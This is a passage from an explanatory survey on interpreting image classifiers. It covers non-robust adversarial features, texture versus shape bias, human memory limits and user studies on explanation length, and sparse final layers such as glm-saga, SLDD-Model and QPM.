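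A concept description depends on a detector that people cannot read. The sentence "it has wheels, so it is a car" is clear, but the value of "has wheels" comes from a function of thousands of numbers that may be measuring metal instead. A person who checks only the sentence has not checked the detector, which is harder to do. The same problem affects networks that predict concepts first and then classes, where some concepts are also harder to learn than the classes they explain.

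A longer vocabulary of concepts leaves out less information but gives people more features to read. This trade-off may be less severe for a narrow collection of pictures, where a short vocabulary could be enough.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

All of this assumes that people could have concepts for the useful information in a picture. The best reason to doubt that comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Ilyas and colleagues argued that these errors come from patterns that do predict the class but that people don't perceive, whereas many researchers had treated the errors as glitches.

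For two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if its sign tends to match the class, and robust if this remains true after the most damaging small change δ to each picture x:

useful: average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robust: average of [the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the allowed changes to an image can move the feature by only 0.1, it still separates cats from dogs, so it is robust. If they can move it by 3, they can flip its sign, so the feature is useful on unchanged images but non-robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels can be non-robust in this way because thousands of tiny changes add up.

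To find out whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which every label looks wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on normal pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "every dog becomes a frog".
3. They altered the picture very slightly until the network put it in the target class.
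4. They relabelled the picture with the target class, so that a picture that still looks like a dog now had the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the alteration was tiny. If it were spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, each value would change by about two steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

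| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Under the fixed rule in the bottom row, a network that learned what dogs look like would call every normal dog a frog and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gets 10%, so it learned a good deal from alterations that people can't see, even though visible features reliably predicted the training labels.

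Ilyas and colleagues concluded that "a tail" or "ears" is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well. They wrote that while models rely on non-robust features, we can't expect explanations that are "both human-meaningful and faithful to the models themselves". A non-robust feature passes the test of use and fails the other three, the opposite of the snow detector. If networks depend on many such features, we won't get a complete set of semantic features however well we name units.

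Other researchers replied within months, several with new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations contained faint traces of visible features, and tested this by training a linear model that could use only robust features. After training on the random-target pictures, the model classified 23.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so leakage explains part of the 63.3%, possibly a larger part than this simple model could detect. After training on the fixed-rule pictures, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. Goh therefore accepted that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-rule result.

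Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from mislabelled pictures without the alterations. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training pictures it got wrong, and labelled each one with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on normal ones. On this reading, the first network's errors pass on what it had learned to the second. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that this copying of useful features was exactly their hypothesis. If the first network labels a horse on a green background as a frog, the second learns to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. But people can see a green background, so learning from labels that look absurd does not by itself prove that the features are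 invisible to people. The fixed-rule experiment is better evidence of invisible features.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures so that one network moved towards a wrong class while ten others still answered correctly. A new network trained on the altered pictures scored only 2.5% on normal ones, so the alterations contained nothing useful and were quirks of one network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never ruled out such bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these alterations from those that contain useful features.

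Nakkiran's repeat of the original experiment shows more about how networks use visible and invisible patterns. With one way of limiting the size of the alterations, the new network gave 33.2% of test pictures their normal label and 27.3% the label that their visible content had carried in training. With another, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. The networks evidently used both kinds of pattern, in proportions that depended on how the alterations were limited.

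Some non-robust features may also be more meaningful to people than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which a slight alteration can disturb. As *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises it, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only when a model is trained to predict labels.

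These replies weaken the objection but don't refute it. Ordinary networks do learn from predictive patterns that people don't see. The accuracies in the table show how well such patterns predict on their own, but they don't show what share of an ordinary network's decision depends on them.

Recent work suggests that non-robust features are still a problem. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports them in medical images, where they look like noise when isolated. *Natural Jammers* identifies unaltered test photographs on which standard networks do worse than networks trained to resist alterations, and attributes the difference to non-robust features.

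Training can change which features a network uses. Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features a resistant network relies on. Ordinary training on this set produced an accurate network that was much harder to fool. In the biomedical study, a resistant network's heatmaps were more anatomically meaningful than a standard network's. So people may have to build semantic features in during training instead of expecting to find them afterwards.

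### Texture or shape

Texture poses a milder problem because people can see it, though they don't expect a network to rely on it. Geirhos and colleagues tested the shape hypothesis with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose among 16 classes, and four networks classified the same pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and AlexNet, which had the highest rate of the four networks, chose it 42.9% of the time.

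The cat's outline was easy to name and mostly unused, which a heatmap over the animal's body would not have revealed.

The bias towards texture came largely from the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. Another, trained on both the repainted and original pictures and then again on the originals alone, classified 76.7% of normal photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. In this case, moving a network towards the features people use did not reduce its accuracy.

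The size of the original effect is now in doubt. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in such pictures. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, people scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, so many of the textures, such as elephant skin, were not clearly recognisable. The usual score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Using cleaner pictures and a different measure, the researchers put ResNet-50's preference for texture at 0.49, close to neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds that background texture distorts the score.

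In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour separately instead of setting them against each other. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which would put them around the middle of the ladder, at parts rather than whole objects. Newer designs and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. Models for everyday photographs rely most on shape, while medical models put more weight on colour and models for satellite and aerial pictures put more weight on texture.

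Large recent models tend to rely more on shape than on texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues found this in every version they tested of OpenCLIP, which learns from pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models that answer questions about pictures also seem to use shape by default, but that rewording the prompt can shift them towards texture. Smaller models trained in the standard way may not have changed much. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that they still relied mostly on texture on a small benchmark of pictures whose shape and texture conflict, and that training with language guidance moved them towards shape.

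## How many features a person can use

A set of features can be too long for a person to read even if every feature in it is meaningful. Researchers mostly agree that explanations should be short, but "short" can refer to three different numbers, and researchers often switch between them without saying so.

### Three ways to count

Two of the numbers are total features and features per decision, which are those that enter one prediction or describe one class. The third is features shown, meaning those that the reader actually sees. The models described so far differ on all three:

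| Model | Total | Per decision | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | 56 graphs | 56 | 56 |
| Hospital readmission model | 4,456 terms | often fewer than 100 that matter | 6 |
| Last layer of ResNet-50, with a heatmap | 2,048 units | up to 2,048 | none |

The total number of features determines how long it takes to check a whole model, and the number used per decision determines how much work it takes to check one prediction completely. A designer can show as few features as they like by leaving out the rest. Caruana and colleagues left terms out of their display of the readmission model, but the model still added all of them up.

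*Probabilistic Conceptual Explainers* (2024) uses "sparsity" to mean few concepts per image and "parsimony" to mean few concepts across a whole dataset. If three images each use a different concept from a list of four, every explanation is sparse, but the list is longer than it needs to be because no image uses the fourth concept.

The number of features counted for a single decision depends on a cut-off. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) counts how many concepts it takes, on average, to reach 90% of a class score. If five features contribute 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the count is three, although all five affect the score.

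### Seven items, or four

Arguments for short explanations often appeal to the limits of short-term memory. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), which discusses explaining models of tabular data through typical examples, calls for a counterpart to "Miller's 7 ± 2 rule". *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) also cites these limits, and notes that popular methods arbitrarily use 10 or 25 concepts.

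The rule comes from the psychologist George Miller, whose paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) described two separate limits. One is on how many levels of a single quantity, such as pitch, a person can identify. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They never confused two or three tones, but often made mistakes with five or more. People could reliably tell apart about six pitches, five loudnesses or four strengths of salt water.

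The other limit is the span of immediate memory, the number of items a person can repeat after hearing them once. People could repeat about nine binary digits or five one-syllable words. Miller called it a "fundamental mistake" to treat the two limits as the same, and suspected that the number seven recurred only by "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

Memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each contains. A beginner at Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, and later hears letters and then words. In an experiment Miller describes, the psychologist Sidney Smith practiced converting groups of binary digits into single numbers until he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who had studied these conversions for five or ten minutes improved less than expected, apparently because they lost part of the next group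 while translating the last.

*The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed later experiments and put the limit at about four chunks when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger ones.

Neither memory limit applies to an explanation that readers can keep looking at. Cowan excludes tasks in which the items remain visible during recall, because people can report a few items, then look again for more. Someone can check a supermarket receipt with 30 items without memorising it, and could check 30 feature weights in the same way.

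Memory matters when people can't see the explanation while they use it. Colin, Fel and colleagues removed the heatmaps before asking people to predict a model's output, so participants had to remember a rule. A memory limit of about four chunks may be relevant to this task, though neither Miller nor Cowan tested anything like it.

How many features a person can hold in memory probably depends on what the features mean. Cowan excludes experiments with nonsense words because people may store each word as several syllables. By analogy, "red crest" may take up one place in memory, while a texture that needs a sentence to describe may take up several.

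### Apartment prices with two features or eight

Experiments on explanations are better evidence than memory spans. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the prediction.

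All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own price.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. In a pilot study, their own estimates, made before they saw the model's predictions, were also closer to those predictions, probably because they remembered that the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

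People who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than any other group, including people who saw no weights. This result appeared in both experiments and is some of the best evidence that a longer explanation can do harm. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The eight-feature model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, which may have confused people regardless of how many other weights they saw.

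Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. Those with the small, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than those with the large, hidden one, although everyone would have done better on average by simply accepting the model's price. The third experiment measured this differently. People first gave their own price, and the researchers calculated how far they then moved towards the model's:

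weight of advice = |final price − first price| / |model's price − first price|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added so much to the price for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The effect was absent in the third experiment, where people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model. It returned in the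 fourth, but was not statistically significant among people who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. People can easily hold two weights in memory, yet showing them the weights made them miss a large error, so having few features doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice mistakes.

The pneumonia model's graphs exposed the asthma rule to readers who had a different task from the apartment buyers. Caruana and colleagues were examining the model itself, while the buyers were using a model to price one apartment after another. The apartment model's weights were also useful to people looking for errors. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by using the weights to work out where the model would fail.

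### Rules about aliens

Two related studies varied the parts of an explanation separately. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people rules about the food or medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) also asked participants to work out a recommendation and to decide whether a change in the alien's situation would make a given recommendation right or wrong.

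The researchers varied the number of lines, how often a condition appeared, and the number of new intermediate concepts, such as "windy", defined as "checking the news or coughing". Some sets of rules named the concept, while others spelled out its definition wherever it was needed. The table shows how much each change slowed people who answered correctly, as a range across the food and medicine versions.

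| Change | Extra time, Narayanan and colleagues | Extra time, Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | about 6 seconds |
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more appearance of each condition | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 12 to 15 seconds | 8 to 13 seconds |

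Each new concept added more time than each extra line, and repetition had little effect. Part of this difference probably comes from the experiment's design, because people needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply. An extra concept therefore increased the number of features they had to use per decision, whereas an extra line mostly increased the number they were shown.

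Both teams had expected that breaking up a long condition and naming part of it would help people, but it slowed them down. "Windy" was an arbitrary label here, so readers had to look up what it stood for, much like Smith's volunteers with their half-learned codes. They wouldn't have to look up a familiar word such as "beak". Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity makes a difference.

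None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in the later study. Narayanan and colleagues found small effects in the earlier one. In the medicine version, accuracy fell with more lines and rose with more new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made people concentrate. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed and could reread the rules, so the added difficulty mostly slowed them down. They were also good at such puzzles, since the researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions, keeping 452 of 600 participants in the earlier study and 367 of 900 in the later one.

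### Ticking concepts in photographs

The apartments and aliens had their features already written down, but with photographs, a person also has to see whether each feature is present. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) question the labelled pictures and hard-to-learn concepts behind such explanations. They also tested how well people recognise concepts in photographs as the number of concepts grows.

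The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and the researchers imitated its output with a weighted sum of concepts. In one example, the score for "golf course" starts at 3.71. Grass adds 2.61, sky adds 1.85 and a building subtracts 1.94. A photograph with grass and sky but none of the other listed concepts scores 3.71 + 2.61 + 1.85 = 8.17.

Of the 125 participants recruited online, 100 saw a photograph, a checklist of concepts and the formulas for four scenes. As they ticked the concepts in the photograph, the computer updated each scene's score. They then chose the scene that the network had probably predicted. The checklist had 8 concepts for 25 participants, 16 for another 25 and 32 for the other 50. The remaining 25 participants had no concepts and instead saw ten example photographs for each scene.

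| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Median time per photograph | Network's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would identify the prediction 25% of the time. For the three concept groups, the last column shows whether the scene with the highest score, based on the concepts a person ticked, was the network's prediction. It therefore measures how well people recognised concepts, not whether they could add up weights.

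The researchers also used only photographs for which ticking the concepts correctly would give the right answer, so mistakes in recognising concepts were enough to lower accuracy from 100% to about 64%, even with eight concepts. People disagree with the labels about what a photograph contains, even for words that seem clear, such as "wall" and "plant".

The advantage over example photographs is doubtful. With 25 people per group and standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points, a gap of about five points could easily be due to chance. Looking at the examples also took a third less time than ticking eight concepts.

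In the second part of the study, participants saw a chart of how often explanations of different sizes matched the network's prediction, and chose the size they preferred. Larger explanations matched more often, but only 6% of participants chose 64 concepts. Another 28% chose up to 8, 33% up to 16 and 21% up to 32, which leaves about 12% who chose 4.

### Is 32 an upper bound?

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites this as a "strict upper bound of 32" and adds that accuracy was highest with eight concepts. Most of the paper's own explanations have eight or fewer, which it takes as a sign that they suit people.

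The experiment doesn't establish a limit on how many concepts a person can use. Nobody did the ticking task with more than 32, so it can't show whether performance gets worse beyond that number. The share of predictions identified hardly changed up to 32 concepts. It was 1.2 percentage points higher with eight concepts than with 32, a difference far too small to make eight the best number.

Recognition fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts and by another 4.2 points between 16 and 32, so there was no sudden drop at 32. The time rose from 17 to 46 seconds for four times as many concepts. People spent about 2.2 seconds per concept on the short list and 1.4 on the long one, which they may have been hurrying through.

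People who missed more concepts still did equally well on the prediction. One likely reason is that the added concepts carried little weight. In the researchers' example of a 37-concept explanation for "bedroom", a bed adds 4.2 to the score and a flower subtracts 0.1, so overlooking the flower makes almost no difference. If so, the extra concepts mainly wasted the participants' time.

The bound therefore depends mostly on people's preferences, and the same answers could support a different bound. About 94% of people chose 32 concepts or fewer, but about 73% chose 16 or fewer. Their choices also depended on the chart, since people shown a steeper gain from adding concepts might have accepted more.

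The participants were lay people who rated their experience with machine learning at 2.5 out of 5 on average. Ramaswamy and colleagues think that expertise in machine learning wouldn't affect the ticking task, but that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations. Expertise in the subject could also matter, since a radiologist probably recognises 32 findings on an X-ray faster than a lay person recognises 32 objects in a street.

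The comparison with existing methods also mixes different counts. Ramaswamy and colleagues contrast their limit of 32 with methods that use 112, 660 or 1,197 concepts. Those numbers count all the concepts a method can use, while 32 was the length of the checklist shown to a participant. A method can draw on 660 concepts but describe each scene with five, as in one of the paper's tables. Even the checklist was longer than the formulas used to score scenes. In the practice example, the checklist had 11 concepts, but one scene's score used eight and another's used two.

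The study does support the weaker conclusion that when people have to look for every concept themselves, longer lists take more time and lead them to miss more concepts. Most people also don't want lists of 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues cut the 32-concept task from ten photographs to five because it was too long and overwhelming.

The content of the list may matter as much as its length. In the user study for *Clarity* (2026), people saw a list of concepts, coloured by whether each supported or opposed the model's prediction, and judged whether the model was right. Lists with a few relevant concepts looked cleaner, while long lists that mixed support and opposition made the prediction look arbitrary. In an example from a collection of scene photographs, one method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, only 11 of them correct.

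How many concepts an explanation needs is a separate question from how many a person can read. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* found that with some methods, adding concepts barely improved how well the explanation matched the model, or made the match worse. With two other methods, the match improved quickly and then levelled off, and the paper treats that point as a natural place to stop adding concepts.

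### Grouping features

If thousands of features are too many to read, a program can combine them before showing them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does this with matrix factorization, a way of approximating a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. The table has a row for each position in the picture and a column for each unit. With six groups, the approximation is

a(p, u) ≈ s1(p)·w1(u) + s2(p)·w2(u) + ... + s6(p)·w6(u)

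where a(p, u) is the output of unit u at position p, s1(p) is the strength of group 1 at that position, and w1(u) is how much unit u belongs to group 1. None of the strengths or weights can be negative, which in the authors' experience makes the groups more meaningful.

ResNet-50's last feature maps contain 49 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers for one picture. Summarizing them with six groups reduces this to 12,582 numbers, and the reader sees only six small maps, each with a picture of what the group responds to. Units that respond together, such as several detectors for floppy ears, can be in the same group.

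The article acknowledges that any grouping loses information and the designer has to choose what to preserve. Its example preserves the units' outputs, which show what the network detects but not what affects the class score. A large patch of snow could take up one of the six groups even if snow has no effect on that score.

The program also has to calculate new groups for every picture. Six groups for each of 1,000 pictures make 6,000 groups, and the third group in one picture has no fixed counterpart in the next. As with LIME's superpixels, a reader can use the groups to examine one decision but still has no list of what the network relies on overall.

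### Arranging features in a hierarchy

A hierarchy keeps all the features and groups them under headings. With 10,000 features and ten entries under every heading, a reader can reach any feature in four steps, reading only 40 labels. Image features seem to suit this arrangement, since a bird has a head and a head has a beak. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also proposes choosing the groups in each layer so that they combine into the groups of later layers, although its authors are not confident they have found the best way to do so.

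The headings also add work, because each of the 1,110 in this hierarchy is another feature whose meaning somebody has to check. If a feature that responds to snow sits under "bird parts" because snow and birds often appear together in the training pictures, a reader who trusts the heading won't find it.

Smith's memory experiment suggests that familiar headings could help a lot, and the alien experiments suggest that unfamiliar ones would slow people down. Headings like "head" and "wing" would probably work, but one invented for a mixture of textures might take up more time than it saves. None of these studies tested a hierarchy of image features.

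### Searching instead of reading

A person with a specific question may only need to look up the relevant features in a model, as they would look up a word in a dictionary, so the total number of features hardly matters. For example, someone who suspects that a classifier recognises quills by the hands holding them could search its features for "hand" and look at the weights. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes somewhat similar displays, which filter units by their effect on a chosen class and show more detail when the user points at one.

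However, a search depends on accurate labels. If a unit that responds to fingers is labeled "pale stripes", a search for "hand" will miss it. With thousands of features, a program usually has to write the labels, and programs make mistakes too.

People also have to know what to search for. Caruana and colleagues already suspected the asthma rule, so they would have confirmed it by searching, but they might have missed what they found in the chest-pain and heart-rate graphs.

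Sorting features by their contribution to the score can show readers a feature they wouldn't have thought to ask about. But the top of the list may account for little of the decision. Suppose the ten largest features each add 0.3 to a score and the other 2,038 each add 0.005. The ten add 3.0 in total and the rest add about 10.2, so the ten account for less than a quarter of the score. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that understanding the many units with slight effects would take hours of human work. A display could at least print the share of the score that its visible features account for.

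## Keeping only a few learned features per class

The simplest way to get a small set of features from a network is to change only its final layer. If most of the weights in ResNet-50's final layer were exactly zero, someone studying how the network recognises quills would have a couple of dozen features to look at instead of 2,048.

### A final layer made mostly of zeros

Wong and colleagues run every training picture through a trained network, record its pooled features and fit a new final layer to them. They use the elastic net, a standard statistical method that adds a penalty for large weights. For a model that predicts a number, the elastic net finds the weights β that minimise

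(1/2N) · Σ(prediction − target)² + λ · [α · Σ|β| + (1 − α)/2 · Σβ²]

Here N is the number of pictures, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the absolute values of the weights and their squares. For classification, a measure of classification error replaces the squared error.

The absolute-value part of the penalty sets some weights to exactly zero. Suppose a single feature has weight b without a penalty. With a penalty on the absolute value alone, the best weight is b − λ when b is above λ, and zero when b is between −λ and λ. If λ is 0.3, a weight of 1.0 shrinks to 0.7 and a weight of 0.2 becomes zero. A penalty on the square alone would shrink 0.2 to about 0.15 but never to zero. The squared part is included because it makes strongly correlated features enter the model together.

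Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the program fits a series of layers, called the regularization path. It starts with λ so high that every weight is zero, then lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value. Each solution is the starting point for the next, and more features get nonzero weights as λ falls. Standard software was too slow for this, so Wong and colleagues wrote a solver called glm-saga, which computes the path for ImageNet's million or so pictures in about six hours.

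To choose a layer from the path, Wong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training pictures and took the sparsest layer whose accuracy on them was within 5% of the best. They call this threshold illustrative, and a user who cares more about accuracy could choose a denser layer. On ImageNet, the layer they picked used 20 to 30 features per class and classified 72.2% of test pictures correctly, compared with 74.0% for the original layer.

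They also checked whether a reader could get the same benefit by looking only at the original layer's largest weights. Keeping only the ten largest weights for each class reduced that layer's accuracy to 58.5%. Keeping only the other 2,038 gave 55.2%, so a list of the top ten would have left out much of what the layer used to classify images. For the sparse layer, keeping the ten largest weights gave 69.8%, and keeping the rest gave only 10.8%.

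### Guessing which picture the model prefers

To test whether people understand the sparse layer better, Wong and colleagues showed online annotators five features that the model uses for one class, without naming the class. Each feature came with its weight and a computer-generated picture that strongly activates it. The annotators then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for the class.

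Annotators chose the right photograph in 63.0% of cases with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original dense layer, where guessing gives 33.3%. They did better with the sparse layer whether or not the right photograph showed an object of the class, although their accuracy with that layer was higher when it did (72.2%) than when it didn't (57.3%).

This is good evidence that sparsity helps, but it has limits. Annotators saw only a fraction of the about 39 features per class that the sparse layer used in this test. They saw a much smaller fraction for the dense layer, which probably explains much of the gap, since both layers draw on the same 2,048 features. The task was also easier than telling two similar birds apart would be, because the three photographs came from well-separated places in the model's ranking of test pictures for that class: the top 0.01%, the top 1% to 2%, and the top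 5% to 10%.

The test also used a network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist tiny alterations to its input, because pictures generated from the features of ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. With its sparse layer, this network classified 57.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, about 16 points less than the ordinary network with its full layer. Most of that loss came from training the network to resist alterations, and only a small part came from removing weights.

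The sparse layer also helped find mistakes in an ordinary network. Setting one feature to zero corrected over 30% of the misclassifications. Annotators who didn't know the correct or predicted class agreed that the top feature for the wrong class was visible in about 71% of the misclassified pictures, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. The researchers also added patterns to photographs that annotators had identified as background. Adding a chain-link fence could change the model's prediction to "baseball player", and adding water could change it to "snorkel".

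### Few per class, many in total

Twenty features per class can still add up to a thousand or more, because different classes use different features. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used glm-saga to fit layers with only five features per class. The layer for CUB-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, used 809 different features, and the layer for ImageNet used 1,627.

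An explanation with few features per class can also be uninformative. If a network has a feature that responds only to robins, it can recognise a robin from that feature alone, and the explanation is that the picture looks like a robin because the robin feature is active. This happens in practice. With a newer set of trained weights for ResNet-50, a sparse layer with an average of 1.1 features per class still classified 66% of ImageNet correctly. One remedy is to allow fewer features than classes, so that classes have to share them.

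### Fifty features, five at a time

Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, limit both numbers. Their SLDD-Model (short for "sparse low-dimensional decision") uses 50 features in total and an average of five per class, a number they base on Miller's "seven plus or minus two". They build it in four steps:

1. They train an ordinary network with an extra term, the diversity loss, that spreads its features over different parts of the picture.
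2. They select 50 of the 2,048 features with a modified glm-saga. It lowers the penalty until one new feature enters the model, keeps that feature, and starts again until it has 50.
3. They compute a regularization path for those 50 features, take a solution with at most ten per class on average, and delete the smallest weights until the average is five.
4. They freeze this final layer and retrain the rest of the network, so that the features adapt to the classes that use them.

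To calculate the diversity loss, the program rescales each feature's map so that its values add up to one, then multiplies the map by the strength of the feature's response and by its weight for the predicted class. At each position it keeps only the highest value among all the features, then adds up these values and negates the sum. Suppose two features are each active at only one position, and both maps are multiplied by one. The loss is −1 if they share a position and −2 if they don't. Because training lowers the loss, it moves the features apart.

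Norrenbrock and colleagues want each feature to capture a different concept, but their training loss only makes features respond in different parts of the image. Because the colour and shape of a bird's bill are in the same place, the loss discourages the network from learning a separate feature for each. The loss raised the accuracy of the finished bird models from 83.4% to 84.0%.

The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy before and after retraining. For ImageNet, the researchers skipped the first step and started from an already trained network.

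| Final layer | CUB birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 features for every class | 86.6% | 76.1% |
| Five per class out of 2,048, before retraining | 84.0% | 62.2% |
| Five per class out of 2,048, after retraining | 86.5% | 76.7% |
| Five per class out of 50, before retraining | 81.7% | 44.8% |
| Five per class out of 50, after retraining | 84.0% | 72.8% |

The finished model loses 2.6 points on birds and 3.3 on ImageNet, which is a small price for removing 98% of the features. (The 76.7% doesn't show that sparsity improves accuracy, since the dense ImageNet network had no extra training.)

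Retraining makes a much larger difference on ImageNet than on birds. The 50 features the program selected could correctly classify fewer than half of the ImageNet pictures, and retraining added 28 percentage points. So this method adapts 50 selected features to the task more than it finds a small set that already works inside an existing network. The result therefore teaches people little about the original network, though that may not matter if they are free to replace it.

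### A code for every class

The SLDD-Model's weights can be positive or negative and of any size, and some classes have more features than others, so two classes are hard to compare. Norrenbrock and colleagues removed these differences in QPM, the "quadratic programming enhanced model". Each class gets five of the 50 features, all with a weight of one, and its score is the sum of those five feature values with no added constant.

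A solver chooses the 50 features and the five for each class together. It maximises

Σ A(c,d) · w(c,d) · s(d) − Σ R(d,d′) · s(d) · s(d′) + Σ b(d) · s(d)

where s(d) is 1 if the model keeps feature d, and w(c,d) is 1 if class c uses it. A(c,d) is the correlation between the feature and the class label over the training pictures. R(d,d′) measures how similar two features are, so the second sum penalises duplicates. The last term, b(d), is a bonus for features that respond to a small area. The solver must also give every class five features and may not give two classes the same five. For ImageNet this takes about 11 hours, after which the researchers retrain the network as before.

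QPM classified 85.1% of the bird pictures and 74.2% of ImageNet correctly. Under the same conditions, the SLDD-Model scored 84.5% and 72.7%.

Two classes are easiest to compare when their codes differ in only one feature, but in QPM only about 26 of the 19,900 pairs of bird species (0.13%) share four of their five features. *CHiQPM* therefore requires the solver to produce at least 100 such pairs, guided by which species are similar in the original network. Its accuracy was 85.3% on birds and 75.3% on ImageNet, the latter less than a percentage point below that of the dense network.

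Forcing similar classes to share features creates a problem in training. If two species share all but one feature, ordinary training corrects nearly only the feature that separates them. In a small example in *CHiQPM*, the correction to that feature was roughly 4,000 times as large as the corrections to the shared ones. The feature would then tend to pick up anything else that distinguishes the species and become a species detector. *CHiQPM* adds a loss that favors stronger responses from all of a class's features than from other features, and it sets negative feature values to zero.

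### Two cowbirds

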